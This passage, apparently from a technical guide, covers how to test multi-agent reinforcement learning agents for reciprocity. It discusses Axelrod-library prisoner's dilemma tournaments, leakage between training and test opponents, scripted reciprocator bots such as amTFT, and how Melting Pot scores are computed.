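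Each of these settings can change the result.

**Match length.** Short matches leave little time to profit from restored cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues ran tens of thousands of tournaments among random selections from 195 library strategies. Strategies that readily cooperated after a partner's defection tended to rank worse. This tendency was about twice as strong when matches had up to a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round as when their length was fixed. Published tests range from 50 rounds to 1,000 in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), where language models wrote the competing strategies.

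Two library strategies, BackStabber and DoubleCrosser, read the match length and defect in the last two rounds. Both made the top 15 in fixed-length tournaments, but neither did when the ending was random. Even if the length is hidden, an agent that can count rounds may learn from experience that matches end at round 200, so the length should vary in training as well as in the test.

The library adds noise by flipping a player's chosen move with some fixed probability. At 5 per cent, about ten of each player's moves are flipped in a 200-round match. The tester should log the intended move as well as the one played, because otherwise a nice agent will seem to have defected first. The tester should also run the test without noise first, so that every defection is deliberate, and then add noise to see whether cooperation recovers.

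Without noise, two deterministic strategies play the same match every time, so repeating it gives no new information. If either player makes random choices, as many trained agents do, the result of a single match can be misleading.

### The 176-strategy tournament

In the best-known use of the library, Harper, Knight and colleagues trained strategies to score well against it and then entered them in a tournament of 176 players (*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017). Players did not know the match length, could not identify or inspect their opponents, and carried nothing over between matches. Each match lasted 200 rounds, and the tournament ran 50,000 times because 53 of the players made random choices.

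The researchers trained five kinds of strategy:

- A lookup table lists a move for every combination of the opponent's first moves, the opponent's latest moves and the player's own latest moves. The best version used two of each, which gives 64 entries.
- A "gambler" is the same table with probabilities of cooperating in place of fixed moves.
- A small neural network receives 17 facts about the match, such as the opponent's first two moves and the total number of defections on each side.
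- A finite state machine has a set of numbered states, and the opponent's last move determines both its next move and its next state.
- A hidden Markov model is a state machine that changes state and chooses moves at random, with trained probabilities.

An evolutionary algorithm produced all the trained strategies except the gamblers. It started with 40 candidates and scored each one over many matches against every training opponent. It then kept the ten best and filled the other places with altered or recombined copies. By default, it ran for 500 generations. The gamblers came from a particle swarm, which moves a group of candidate settings towards the best ones found so far. Harper and colleagues call both methods reinforcement learning, although the strategies improve only between generations, by selection. The strategies did not change during the tournament. Most had been trained to get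 the highest average score, some of them with 5 per cent noise.

Trained strategies took the first 11 places in the tournament without noise. Tit-for-tat won none of the 50,000 repeats. The table lists some of the leading players and their average points per round in both versions of the tournament.

| Strategy | Origin | Without noise | With 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 (lookup table) | Trained without noise | 1st, 2.955 | Below 15th |
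| Evolved HMM 5 (hidden Markov model) | Trained without noise | 2nd, 2.954 | 6th, 2.392 |
| Evolved FSM 16 (state machine) | Trained without noise | 3rd, 2.952 | 10th, 2.375 |
| Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05 (state machine) | Trained with noise | 5th, 2.919 | 3rd, 2.515 |
| Evolved ANN 5 Noise 05 (neural network) | Trained with noise | 11th, 2.864 | 2nd, 2.534 |
| DBS | Written by hand for noisy games | 12th, 2.857 | 1st, 2.573 |

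The top three strategies are too close to rank from one tournament, since their averages typically varied by 0.010 to 0.014 between repeats. Noise had a much larger effect. The winning lookup table fell out of the top 15 when noise was added, while the two strategies trained with noise did well with and without it. DBS, which tries to tell accidental defections from intended ones, won about three quarters of the noisy tournaments.

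Without noise, the leading strategies never defected first, so they cooperated throughout with one another. They also cooperated in every round with always-cooperate, passing up the extra points that defecting would have earned. Harper and colleagues note that several training opponents retaliated harshly, so defecting to test for such a partner would have been risky. The leaders retaliated quickly against weaker strategies that defected, and often outscored them.

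A strategy can score well against this field without being a good reciprocator. PSO Gambler Mem1 came tenth, ahead of every strategy written by hand. It is a memory-one strategy that cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.52 after CD, 0 after DC and 0.12 after DD. Suppose its partner defects once after a long spell of mutual cooperation and then cooperates for good. With probability 0.52, PSO Gambler Mem1 keeps cooperating. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the match, because it never cooperates after DC. After its own defections, it is slightly less likely to cooperate with a partner who cooperated than with one who defected.

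### How unfamiliar the opponents were

The trained strategies had probably faced most of the tournament's opponents in training. Harper and colleagues report a training collection of more than 170 opponents and say that the leaders trained against "a subset of the strategies". Most of the leaders had trained on version 2.2.0 of the library, and the tournament used version 2.13.0. Version 2.2.0 lacked DBS and several other opponents, so these were new to the strategies trained on it, but the published averages do not separate old opponents from new ones.

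A strategy's average over the whole field would hardly change if it did badly against the new opponents. If ten of the 175 opponents were new and the winning lookup table earned half a point a round less from each of them than it would have after training on them, its average would be only 0.03 lower, which is less than its 0.10 lead over DBS. The 50,000 repeats don't help, because they average out luck in the matches but use the same opponents.

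The result shows that an automatic search can find better strategies against a large, varied and known field of opponents than people had written by hand, and that these strategies usually include conditional cooperation. It leaves open how they treat unfamiliar opponents. The later tournaments by Glynatsi and colleagues do not settle this either, because their random selections change how much each opponent counts without adding any new ones. The researchers say they expected the trained strategies to do well for this reason.

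Knight and colleagues' 272-player tournament comes closer. It added the revived 1980 programs, many of which probably had no counterpart in the library when the evolved strategies trained. The 2017 winner, a lookup table, came first again. Omega TFT, a hand-written variant of tit-for-tat, rose from 12th place among the library strategies alone to third in the enlarged field, overtaking most of the trained strategies. But more than three quarters of the players came from the library, so the trained strategies' average against the 1980 programs alone would be a better measure.

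### Tuning an entry to a known field

Vincent and Fryer (2021), in *Top Score in Axelrod Tournament*, developed a small state machine to get the highest score in the library's tournament. They first measured how often the top 80 strategies cooperated after each outcome, then wrote a ten-state machine with similar cooperation rates. It came 35th among roughly 220 strategies. After 50 generations of evolution it reached the top five, and another 500 generations produced a machine that came first.

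The machine scored 2.886 points a round by generation 351 of its evolution, and the final version scored 2.888 in the tournament. Such close agreement is to be expected when the same thing is measured twice, whereas on a test with unfamiliar partners it would be a sign that the agent had generalised well. The winning margin was fragile. Two of the machine's eight states were unreachable, so removing them should not have changed its play, but the six-state version scored 2.878 in the next tournament, only 0.002 ahead of the lookup table from 2017.

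A test library can influence an agent even if the agent never trains on it. Before any automatic training, Vincent and Fryer built the hand-written version of their machine with features copied from the strategies that would be used to rank it. Researchers do something similar when they use an agent's library score to choose its design, training length or best saved version.

### Tests that separate old strategies from new ones

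Cheng and Tang (2021), in *To be a fast adaptive learner*, divided library strategies into "old" ones for training and "new" ones for testing. Their agents played 50-round matches, and they scored each agent by its average points per round minus its opponent's.

| Training method | Old strategies | New strategies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning (learns the value of each move) | 0.522 | 0.301 | 0.221 |
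| Policy gradient (adjusts move probabilities directly) | 1.199 | 1.091 | 0.108 |
| Policy gradient plus records of past matches | 1.288 | 1.116 | 0.172 |

The generalization gaps are modest, but there are two reasons not to read them as evidence of reciprocity. First, Cheng and Tang do not say how they chose the two groups of strategies, and they note that many new strategies are variants of old ones, citing three descendants of tit-for-tat. If each group contained one of these descendants, the agent had effectively met the "new" one before. Second, the scoring rule rewards outscoring a partner rather than reciprocating. Mutual cooperation scores zero, tit-for-tat can never score above zero, and always-defect can never score below it. The modest gaps therefore show that the agent's ability to outscore its partners carried over to the new strategies.

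Recent studies mostly address other questions. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (2025) trained agents against classic and other simple strategies, rewarding them for both their own payoff and their advantage over the opponent. This produced a rule based on the previous two rounds, which earned higher payoffs against nearly all the strategies in the study. Because training had also used classic strategies, this is closer to the 2017 tournament than to a test with unfamiliar partners. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) took 30 fixed strategies from the library and changed the game's payoffs but not the partners.

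### Splitting the library honestly

To test an agent with unfamiliar strategies, a tester has to divide the library before training begins. Dividing it at random doesn't work, because the library contains many near-duplicates. The player list of Harper and colleagues includes five versions of generous tit-for-tat that differ only in how often they forgive, five players that cooperate at random with different fixed probabilities, and ten versions of Go By Majority, which copies the partner's most frequent move. If each strategy has a 20 per cent chance of going into the test group, a test strategy from a set of five near-duplicates has at least one of the other four in training 99.8 per cent of the time.

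The tester should therefore first group strategies into families. Names and source code help, but strategies with unrelated names can behave almost identically. To catch these, the tester can play every strategy against the same few hundred fixed sequences of moves and group the strategies whose responses nearly always match. The sequences need many defections at different points so that the tester can tell nice strategies apart. For strategies that choose at random, the tester should compare cooperation rates over many runs.

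Each whole family then goes into training, validation or test. The validation families are used to choose between designs and saved versions of the agent, and the test families stay unused until the agent is frozen. Meta strategies poll a team of other strategies before each move, and Meta Mixer's team has 173 members. Training against it would expose the agent to much of the test group, so the simplest choice is to leave such players out. Strategies that evolved against the library, like the winners of 2017, are better kept for testing. With few families in the test group, one odd family can dominate the result, so the training should be repeated with different families held out, and each family's results reported separately. Counting each family once also stops ten versions of Go By Majority from outweighing a single grim trigger, which matters because the weight given to each partner can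 reverse a ranking.

Even with a careful split, the library is public and its classic strategies are famous, so somebody outside the project should write or choose more partners and keep them secret until the agent is frozen. Language models can easily supply such programs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, models described strategies in words with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude, then converted them into Python. New programs may still be equivalent to tit-for-tat, so they need the same comparison with the training families. They provide only one unbiased test, because they belong in the validation group once the developers have seen the results.

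Randomly drawn memory-one strategies are a useful addition because there is no finite list to memorise. The tester draws the four probabilities that define each strategy, and a fifth for the opening move. If the agent also trained on random memory-one partners, the tester should report these as new strategies from a familiar family.

Drawing every probability evenly between 0 and 1 has a drawback, which is easiest to see with partners who respond only to the agent's last move. Let such a partner cooperate with probability p after the agent cooperates and q after it defects. Ignoring the first round, steady cooperation earns the agent 3p points a round and steady defection earns 1 + 4q. Cooperation pays better only if

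3p > 1 + 4q

which holds for just one in six even draws. Against the other five, an agent that always defects does better than one that always cooperates. A test of reciprocity needs more partners who reward cooperation, so the tester should draw a fixed share of them from the region where the inequality holds and report their results separately from the rest.

An agent may score lower against held-out partners because they are unfamiliar or because they are harder to earn points from. To find out which, the tester can train a second agent the same way but with the held-out library families included, then compare the two agents on those families. If both score 2.4 points a round, the families are hard for this kind of agent. If the second scores 2.9 and the first 2.4, the missing experience accounts for the difference, provided the gap is larger than the usual variation between training runs.

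## Building scripted reciprocators for games that unfold over many steps

The strategies in the Axelrod library only choose between C and D, so none of them can play Coins or Clean Up. Testers have to build their own reciprocating partners for these games. Tit-for-tat's rule of repeating the other player's last action does not work, because no single action counts as defecting. A player in Coins moves up, down, left or right. A step left may take it towards its own coin or the other player's, and a bot that copied the step would be doing something unrelated elsewhere on the board. Defection can also be slow to take effect, as when a player in Clean Up stays among the apples while waste builds up elsewhere.

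In a game that unfolds over many steps, a scripted reciprocator needs one policy for cooperating and another for punishing, a detector that estimates whether its partner is defecting, and rules for when to start and stop punishing. Tit-for-tat only has to copy the partner's last move, but in these longer games the tester has to build each part, and a fault in any of them can look like a fault in the agent under test.

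### Policies for cooperating and punishing

Several designs use the two kinds of policy that Lerer and Peysakhovich trained for Coins: a cooperative policy trained on the sum of both players' rewards and a selfish policy trained on the player's own reward. The selfish policy works as a punishment because the partner's best reply is to be selfish too, which leaves both worse off than cooperating. The cooperative policy is harder to get right. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that a bot using any cooperative policy can cooperate with a partner using another, but Eccles and colleagues point out that training on total reward may not produce a unique policy in Clean Up. A bot that learned to eat while others clean could look like a free-rider to a partner that takes turns.

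Training on the sum of rewards also requires access to the partner's rewards. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, the method of *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, avoids this. The agent learns a function Q that estimates its own future reward from the state and both players' actions. To estimate how the partner is doing, it evaluates Q with the roles reversed, using a learned model of how the partner responds to each of its actions. It then trains two policies on these values:

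- Cooperative value = Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted response, own action)
- Punishing value = Q(own action, partner's action) − α × Q(partner's predicted response, own action)

The weight α sets how much the partner's outcome matters, and can differ between the two policies. Reversing the roles makes sense only if both players have the same actions and similar incentives, though their payoffs don't have to be identical.

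The minus sign makes the second policy hostile rather than just selfish. In CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Clean Up, players can zap each other out of action for five rounds. The bots played a partner learning by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A bot that switched between the two policies attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for a bot that always used the cooperative one. The partner cleaned more when the bot switched, but the pair's total reward was 16, compared with 18 when the bot always cooperated. The spreads over five runs overlap, so this difference in reward may be chance. Still, when the bot zaps a partner that would otherwise be cleaning, the bot gets fewer apples too.

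### Detecting defection from the partner's actions

At each step, amTFT compares the partner's action with the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen in the partner's place. If they differ, it estimates what the partner gained:

Gain = Q_partner(state, actual action) − Q_partner(state, cooperative action)

Both terms are the partner's expected future reward if both players cooperate from the next step on. To estimate them, the bot simulates two batches of games from the current position. The partner starts with its actual action in one batch and with the cooperative action in the other, and the gain is the difference between its average rewards. The gain is near zero if the partner takes an equally good route to the same coin, and roughly 1 point if it steps onto the bot's coin.

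The bot adds these gains to a running total W. When W passes a threshold T, it plays the selfish policy for k steps, with k just long enough that

V_partner(cooperation now) − V_partner(k steps of defection, then cooperation) > α × W

The left side is what the partner loses through k steps of mutual defection. Since α is greater than 1, the partner loses more than it gained. The bot then sets W to zero and cooperates again, whatever the partner did during the punishment. Tit-for-tat instead waits for the partner to cooperate first.

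Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, with perfect estimates, the partner does best by cooperating whenever the bot does. The proof requires that permanent mutual defection reduce the partner's payoff by more than any single action could increase it, with an allowance for discounting. In practice the estimates contain errors, and the tester has to choose T and α. With a higher T, the bot tolerates more error but also more theft. A higher α deters theft more strongly but makes each false alarm more damaging.

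Simulating games at every suspicious step is slow, so Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a network to estimate Q directly. Cooperative policies never steal coins, so the network could not learn the value of a theft from games between them. The researchers had to add training games in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour. The resulting network could maintain cooperation in Coins, but less efficiently than simulation.

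The running total in amTFT also has no lower limit. A partner that wanders about or takes poor routes builds up negative gains, and could then steal several coins before W climbed back to T. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation prevents this with a different sum:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + δ_t)

Here δ_t is the value the bot would expect from a cooperative partner minus the value of the partner's actual action, both computed from the bot's own cooperative Q. When G passes a threshold, the bot punishes for a fixed K steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperating. This kind of sum is called a CUSUM, and statisticians use it to detect drift in a process. Because G cannot fall below zero, a partner cannot build up a surplus of cooperation to offset later defections.

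*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* tested the switch in an iterated prisoner's dilemma that pays 4 points for defecting on a cooperator. A bot that always used its cooperative policy averaged 0.7 points, while its PPO partner averaged 3.7. When a frozen bot switched between its policies, the pair earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points, compared with 2 for two PPO agents. In the traveller's dilemma, where each player is tempted to name a slightly lower number than the other, a frozen bot and its partner reached 19.3 of 20 points. The pair reached 16.8 when the bot was still learning its policies, so testers have good reason to finish training a bot before using it.

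### Detecting defection from the bot's own reward

Both of these detectors need to see what the partner does. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) designed a bot that looks only at its own total reward. They tested it in Fishery, where two players on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if they are not caught they swim to the other side and mature, and are then worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish alone, and a bot can infer that its partner is cooperating only from the mature fish that arrive.

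The bot cooperates as long as its total reward at step t is above

T_t = (1 − α) × R_CC(t) + α × R_CD(t)

and plays the selfish policy otherwise. To find R_CC(t), the bot simulates many games between two cooperators and takes a low percentile of the totals at step t. R_CD(t) is its average total when it cooperates and the partner defects. In Fishery, Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate the threshold with the 10th percentile and an α of 0.05. At any given step, fewer than a tenth of the simulated cooperative games then fall below the threshold, although the share that dips below it at some point can be larger. A tester can calculate the thresholds once and reuse them, which makes this bot much cheaper to run than amTFT.

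In the long run, the bot cooperates fully with a cooperator, and a partner that keeps the bot's reward below the threshold earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof assumes that average rewards settle at the same level wherever the game starts. Harvest, another game that Eccles and colleagues used, violates this assumption because a patch of apples never regrows once the players pick all its apples.

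The bot forgives when its total reward rises back above the threshold, which can take a long time. With the average returns from Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins tournament and an α of 0.05, and ignoring chance variation, the threshold is 61.8 points per game. Mutual defection earns the bot only 2, so it falls behind by 59.8 points per game. Exploiting a cooperator earns it 109, so it catches up by 47.2 points per game. If a partner defects for the first 100 steps, the partner must then cooperate for about 127 more while the bot takes its coins. The partner can shorten this by giving the bot extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call giving flowers to apologise.

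When cooperation takes many steps, a bot that switches too often between cooperating and defecting can fail to do either. For example, if cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, the bot stays in the middle. To prevent this, Peysakhovich and Lerer use two thresholds, so that the bot cooperates again only after its reward rises well above the level that triggered the punishment.

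They compared this bot with amTFT in a version of the video game Pong, where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Two cooperators just hit the ball back and forth. In a risky version, the player who concedes loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is the same.

| Bot | Version | Self-match | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
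| Always-cooperate | Ordinary | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Own-reward bot | Ordinary | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| amTFT | Ordinary | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Always-cooperate | Risky | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Own-reward bot | Risky | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | Risky | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The two bots do about equally well in the ordinary version. In the risky version, the partner can score several times before the bot loses anything, and a game of 1,000 steps is too short for the losses to average out. The own-reward bot's incentive score becomes negative, so its partner does better by defecting. amTFT evaluates the expected effect of each action, and its score stays positive. However, it scores lower when paired with a copy of itself, probably because it sometimes punishes the copy even though the copy is cooperating. A detector that evaluates actions is the better choice for a short test in a game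 with large random rewards. If the bot cannot see the partner, only the own-reward design will work, and the test has to run longer.

### Matching the partner by degrees

The imitators of Eccles and colleagues have no separate punishing policy. Each learns a single policy under a penalty for being more or less nice than its partner:

Penalty = (own niceness − partner's niceness)²

Niceness is a sum over past actions, in which each action loses a fixed share of its weight at every step. The hand-written measure for Coins counts only thefts, while the Harvest measure depends on how many other apples are near the one a player picks, because apples grow back faster when others are nearby.

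The learned version scores an action by how much it changes the imitator's expected future reward, compared with what the imitator would expect from that partner in that state. In Coins, the network gave an average of −0.35 to taking the wrong coin and values within 0.01 of zero to everything else, so it had learned which action was harmful without being told. But the network learns only from the partner's actions, and the imitator then uses it to score its own actions. This requires a symmetric game, and the scores are unreliable for actions the partner rarely takes. Eccles and colleagues therefore also penalised the imitator for actions its partner would be unlikely to choose. In Clean Up, that penalty alone worked no better than selfish training.

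In Coins, both kinds of imitator achieved less cooperation than amTFT, but Eccles and colleagues give no figures for the gap because they had rebuilt the game. They suggest that an imitator might respond more sharply if it matched the highest and lowest points of its partner's recent niceness instead of a fading average. In Clean Up, they trained a model to predict the players' actions and used it to measure how strongly each player influenced the others. The selfish learner's influence was 0.97 on imitators with a hand-written measure of niceness and 0.35 on those with a learned one, compared with 0.27 between ordinary selfish agents. A tester who needs an easily recognisable reciprocator should therefore write the niceness measure by hand where possible.

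Le Gléau and colleagues set the degree of cooperation by formula instead. If a is the bot's degree of cooperation and b the partner's, both between 0 and 1, the bot's next degree is

a_new = α × a + (1 − α) × (r + (1 − r) × b)

The first term makes the bot change gradually, and r adds some extra cooperation. Without r, two such bots that had both fallen to a cooperation level of 0.4 would stay there. With an α of 0.6 and an r of 0.3, their distance to full cooperation shrinks by 12 per cent at each update. But if r is fixed at 0.3, the bot's cooperation with a constant defector never settles below 0.3. Le Gléau and colleagues tested a version that lowers r when the partner cooperates less than the bot. In a game between pairs of players, this raised the incentive score from 2.1 to 14.7 and the safety score from −6.6 to 0.6.

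### Choosing whom to punish in a group

In a two-player game, only the other player can have defected, but in a group, a bot that stops cleaning in response to one free-rider also punishes everyone who was helping. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* restricts its method to two players for this reason. Eccles and colleagues' imitators all match one designated player. This works with a single focal agent, but when there are several, the tester must choose which one to match.

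Sometimes the player who receives help cannot return it. In Le Gléau and colleagues' game Collect, four players each stay in their own room and pick up coins. When anyone picks up a coin, the player who owns its colour gains 2 points, and a player who picks up somebody else's coin loses 1. In the circular version, A can help only B, B only C, C only D and D only A. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails because A gets no help from B and stops helping.

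Their graph-based version keeps a record of who is helping whom. For each pair of players i and j, it estimates

Help from i to j = [Q_help(action) − Q_selfish(action)] / [V_help − V_selfish]

and sets negative values to zero. Q_help is the value of i's action under a policy that helps j, Q_selfish its value under a policy that helps nobody, and the two V terms are the corresponding values of the state. The bot smooths these estimates over time and adjusts each link in its record by a tit-for-tat rule. It then searches for cycles through which help can flow back to itself, and directs its own help along them. To avoid erratic behaviour, it chooses a new policy only every five steps. In the circular game, groups of these bots achieved a total welfare of 65.3, compared with 5.8 for ordinary tit-for-tat.

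The detector is the weak point. When Le Gléau and colleagues told the bots who was helping whom, the bots scored 14.5 on incentive and 0.3 on safety in the circular game. When the bots had to work this out themselves, the scores fell to −16.0 and −14.1, almost as low as an unconditional cooperator's. Yet total welfare among copies of the bot fell only from 64.9 to 57.9, so a tester who checked these bots only against one another could easily miss that they had almost stopped reciprocating.

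The method also requires a full view of the game and a separate policy for each combination of players to help. Four players require 16 policies, and each additional player doubles the number.

### Puppet bots in Melting Pot

The Melting Pot benchmark needed reciprocators for many different games, and some of them combine learned skills with a hand-written script. Agapiou and colleagues call these bots puppets. The designer first chooses events that the game can report, such as a player cleaning the river or eating an apple, and uses each event as a goal. A neural network receives the current goal as an additional input. During training, the goal changes at random intervals and the network earns reward for following it, so it learns to switch behaviour in the middle of a game. A short program then sets the goal using rules of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour".

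In Clean Up, for example, one puppet cleans whenever at least two other players are cleaning, and a more suspicious one does so only when at least three are. The puppet doesn't have to estimate anyone's future reward, because its script gets each player's current behavior directly from the game. The rule is easy to understand, but it can have side effects. In a group of five suspicious puppets, each one's cleaning counts towards the others' thresholds, so they keep one another cleaning even after the focal agents have stopped.

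A puppet also has to work with partners it didn't train with. Leibo and colleagues therefore train some bots alongside others that pursue the game's ordinary rewards, since those others are likely to behave like the agents the bots will later test. They then run each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots, usually a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, and reject it if it doesn't reliably produce the event it was trained to produce.

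This check catches bots that fail often but can miss those that fail occasionally. A bot that misbehaves in 5 per cent of games has a 60 per cent chance of completing 10 episodes without a fault, and a 21 per cent chance of completing 30. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 faultless games. The tester also needs to check a reciprocating puppet's script separately, for instance in games where other players start and stop cleaning at fixed times.

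### Calibrating a bot for Coins

A simple bot for Coins illustrates the effects of threshold and punishment length. The bot plays the cooperative policy and counts how many of its coins the partner has taken. When the count reaches the threshold, the bot plays the selfish policy for a fixed period, then resets the count and cooperates again. In Eccles and colleagues' version of Coins, two perfect cooperators earn about 50 points between them in 500 steps, so each colour supplies roughly one coin every 20 steps and a cooperating partner earns about 0.05 points a step.

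Suppose the bot might face three kinds of partner. On average, a clumsy cooperator accidentally takes one of the bot's coins every 500 steps, an occasional thief takes one every 100 steps, and a selfish partner takes one every 40 steps, which is half of the bot's coins. If thefts happen at random at these rates, the limit has the following effects in a 500-step game.

| Limit on thefts | Chance of punishing the clumsy partner | Chance of missing the occasional thief | Average steps to catch the selfish partner |
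|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 40 |
| 2 | 26% | 4% | 80 |
| 3 | 8% | 12% | 120 |
| 4 | 2% | 27% | 160 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 44% | 200 |

A limit of three keeps both kinds of error fairly low, but a partner who knows the rule can always take two coins without being punished.

The length of the punishment depends on how much the partner gained. Each stolen coin is worth 1 point, so the partner has gained 3 points by the time the bot responds. During mutual defection, each player gets half the coins of each colour. Over 500 steps, the partner would collect 25 coins and lose 2 points for each of the 12.5 coins the bot took from it, for a net score of zero. The partner therefore misses out on the 0.05 points per step it would have earned by cooperating. With an α of 1.5, it has to miss out on 4.5 points, so the punishment lasts 90 steps.

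This is a weak deterrent. With average timings, a selfish partner goes through two rounds of theft and punishment in 500 steps and has time for two more thefts before the game ends. It earns 24 points, compared with 25 for cooperating throughout. With an α of 3, the punishment lasts 180 steps and the selfish partner earns only 18.

Longer punishments can lead to endless retaliation. Suppose the bot plays a copy of itself and punishes it after three accidental thefts. During a punishment lasting 90 steps, the bot takes 2.25 of the copy's coins on average, and the copy has a 39 per cent chance of reaching its own limit of three, even if its count starts at zero. Over 180 steps, the chance is 83 per cent, so a single false alarm will usually lead to a second punishment, which may lead to a third. A trained reciprocator could react in the same way, and a tester who didn't know that the bot had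 punished first might record the agent as an unprovoked defector.

Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, which would help here. If α starts at 1.5 and then doubles, the first punishment still lasts only 90 steps, but a persistently selfish partner again earns 18 points. The bot can also count its own accidental thefts. After taking three of its partner's coins, it would ignore the partner's thefts for the next 90 steps, and so accept a punishment it had provoked.

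Letting old thefts fade from the count, as in Eccles and colleagues' niceness measure, would protect clumsy partners in long games but create another loophole. If the count shrinks by 1 per cent at every step, a partner that takes one coin every 41 steps never reaches the limit of three. It could take 12 coins in 500 steps, about as many as the selfish partner, without triggering a response.

### Checking the bot before the test

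The calculations above assume that the tester knows how often a well-meaning partner makes mistakes. In practice, the tester has to estimate this rate from trial games, ideally with cooperative agents of varying skill. These can be copies of the cooperative policy saved partway through training, or a fully trained copy that sometimes moves at random. amTFT mostly tolerates clumsy partners, because they usually gain nothing from their mistakes. A bot that monitors its own reward cannot distinguish a partner that cleans badly from one that refuses to clean. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation uses the bot's own cooperative policy as its model of a good partner, so it may also react to a partner that cooperates in an unfamiliar way.

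The trial partners should come from training runs without the bot. Peysakhovich and Lerer did this for their Fishery tournament, training 50 pairs of agents and having them play opponents they had never trained with. A useful set of partners includes a skilled cooperator, a weak one, a constant defector, a copy of the bot, and a partner that steals a fixed number of coins at a known time and then cooperates. The tester can use the two cooperators to check whether the bot punishes by mistake, and the last partner to measure how long it takes to respond and how soon it forgives.

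The tester should set the threshold and punishment length from these trials and keep them fixed once the focal agents start playing. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to raise the threshold when a promising agent keeps getting punished, and the bot would no longer be independent of the agent it is testing. The bot should also record at every step whether it is cooperating or punishing, so the tester can tell whether a focal agent defected first or was responding to a punishment.

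## Testing with held-out populations in Melting Pot

Testers who don't want to build their own bots can use an existing set. The largest is Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021 with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios, and expanded in 2022 to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. Several scenarios test reciprocity directly, with partners that play tit-for-tat or grim trigger. The published scores need careful reading because the main measure counts only the focal agents' rewards, and defectors get the highest rewards in some scenarios.

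### How a scenario works

Leibo and colleagues build each test, called a scenario, from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical game, including its map, objects and rules. The background population is the set of held-out bots that fill the other player slots. Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but never with these bots. The test therefore puts agents in a familiar game with unfamiliar partners.

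In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, and the test shows whether a group's cooperation survives a few unfamiliar visitors. In visitor mode, bots outnumber the focal agents, so the focal agents have to adapt to the habits of an unfamiliar group. Testers learn more about how agents treat strangers from visitor mode. In an eight-player resident-mode game with one bot, six of each focal agent's seven possible partners come from its own training group, so its return depends mostly on them. The two-player games have one focal agent and one bot, so every encounter is with a stranger.

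The 2021 version also had a universalization mode, which used no bots and filled every place with copies of one trained agent to show what would happen if everybody behaved that way. In Clean Up, one group of agents trained on shared reward earned 188.6 points each playing together, but only 13.5 when copies of a single member filled all seven places. The group had probably divided the work, with some members cleaning while others ate. In the other modes, the test draws focal agents at random from the trained group, so developers cannot rely on such a fixed division of labour.

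### How returns become scores

The main measure is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal agents. Returns differ widely between games, so Melting Pot rescales them within each scenario:

Score = (agent's return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

An agent that acts at random usually gets the lowest return, and one trained on the test scenario itself usually gets the highest. Leibo and colleagues call the scenario-trained agent an "exploiter" , but that word usually means an agent that learns to exploit the agent under test. Theirs learns to exploit the bots, so "scenario-trained agent" is a clearer name.

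The top of the scale is unreliable when a selfish learner can't solve the scenario. In one Clean Up scenario, three of the seven players are bots that never clean. The scenario-trained agent earned 0 points there because it never learned to clean either, so the best group trained on shared reward set the top of the scale, with 28.4. Agapiou and colleagues list more than a dozen scenarios in version 2.0 where the scenario-trained agent did no better than the random one. In such cases, an agent's score depends on which other agents the researchers tested, and adding a better one lowers the other agents' scores.

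In Coins, a selfish agent can score well when a random agent sets the bottom of the scale. The random agent picks up few coins while its partner takes many of the agent's own, so it finishes with a large negative return. Two selfish agents finish near zero. If the random agent gets −60, the selfish agent 0 and the best agent 20, the selfish agent scores 0.75, although it takes every coin it can reach. Something like this happened in version 2.0, where all the trained agents seemed to do well in Coins. When Agapiou and colleagues watched them play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. A tester can avoid this by publishing the raw returns and using an always-defect agent as the bottom of the scale.

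### The prisoner's dilemma as a game of collecting

In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, players walk around a map collecting green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with an "interaction beam", both receive rewards based on what they have collected. The share of green resources in a player's inventory acts as that player's probability of cooperating. The payoffs in version 2.0 are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Players can see their own inventory but not their partner's, although they may see the partner collecting resources.

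Each player in version 2.0 starts with one resource of each colour, so nobody can cooperate or defect completely. A player who collects four green resources has five green and one red, which counts as cooperating with probability 5/6. The payoffs for collecting four resources of one colour are as follows.

| | Partner collects green | Partner collects red |
|---|---|---|
| **Collect green** | 2.81, 2.81 | 0.69, 4.03 |
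| **Collect red** | 4.03, 0.69 | 1.47, 1.47 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one, because defecting on a cooperator gains 1.22 points instead of 2. To calculate a cooperation rate, the tester must record both inventories at each interaction and choose a cut-off, such as more green than red. The tester should also report the average share of green, because an agent that collects three green and two red counts as cooperative under that cut-off but in effect often defects.

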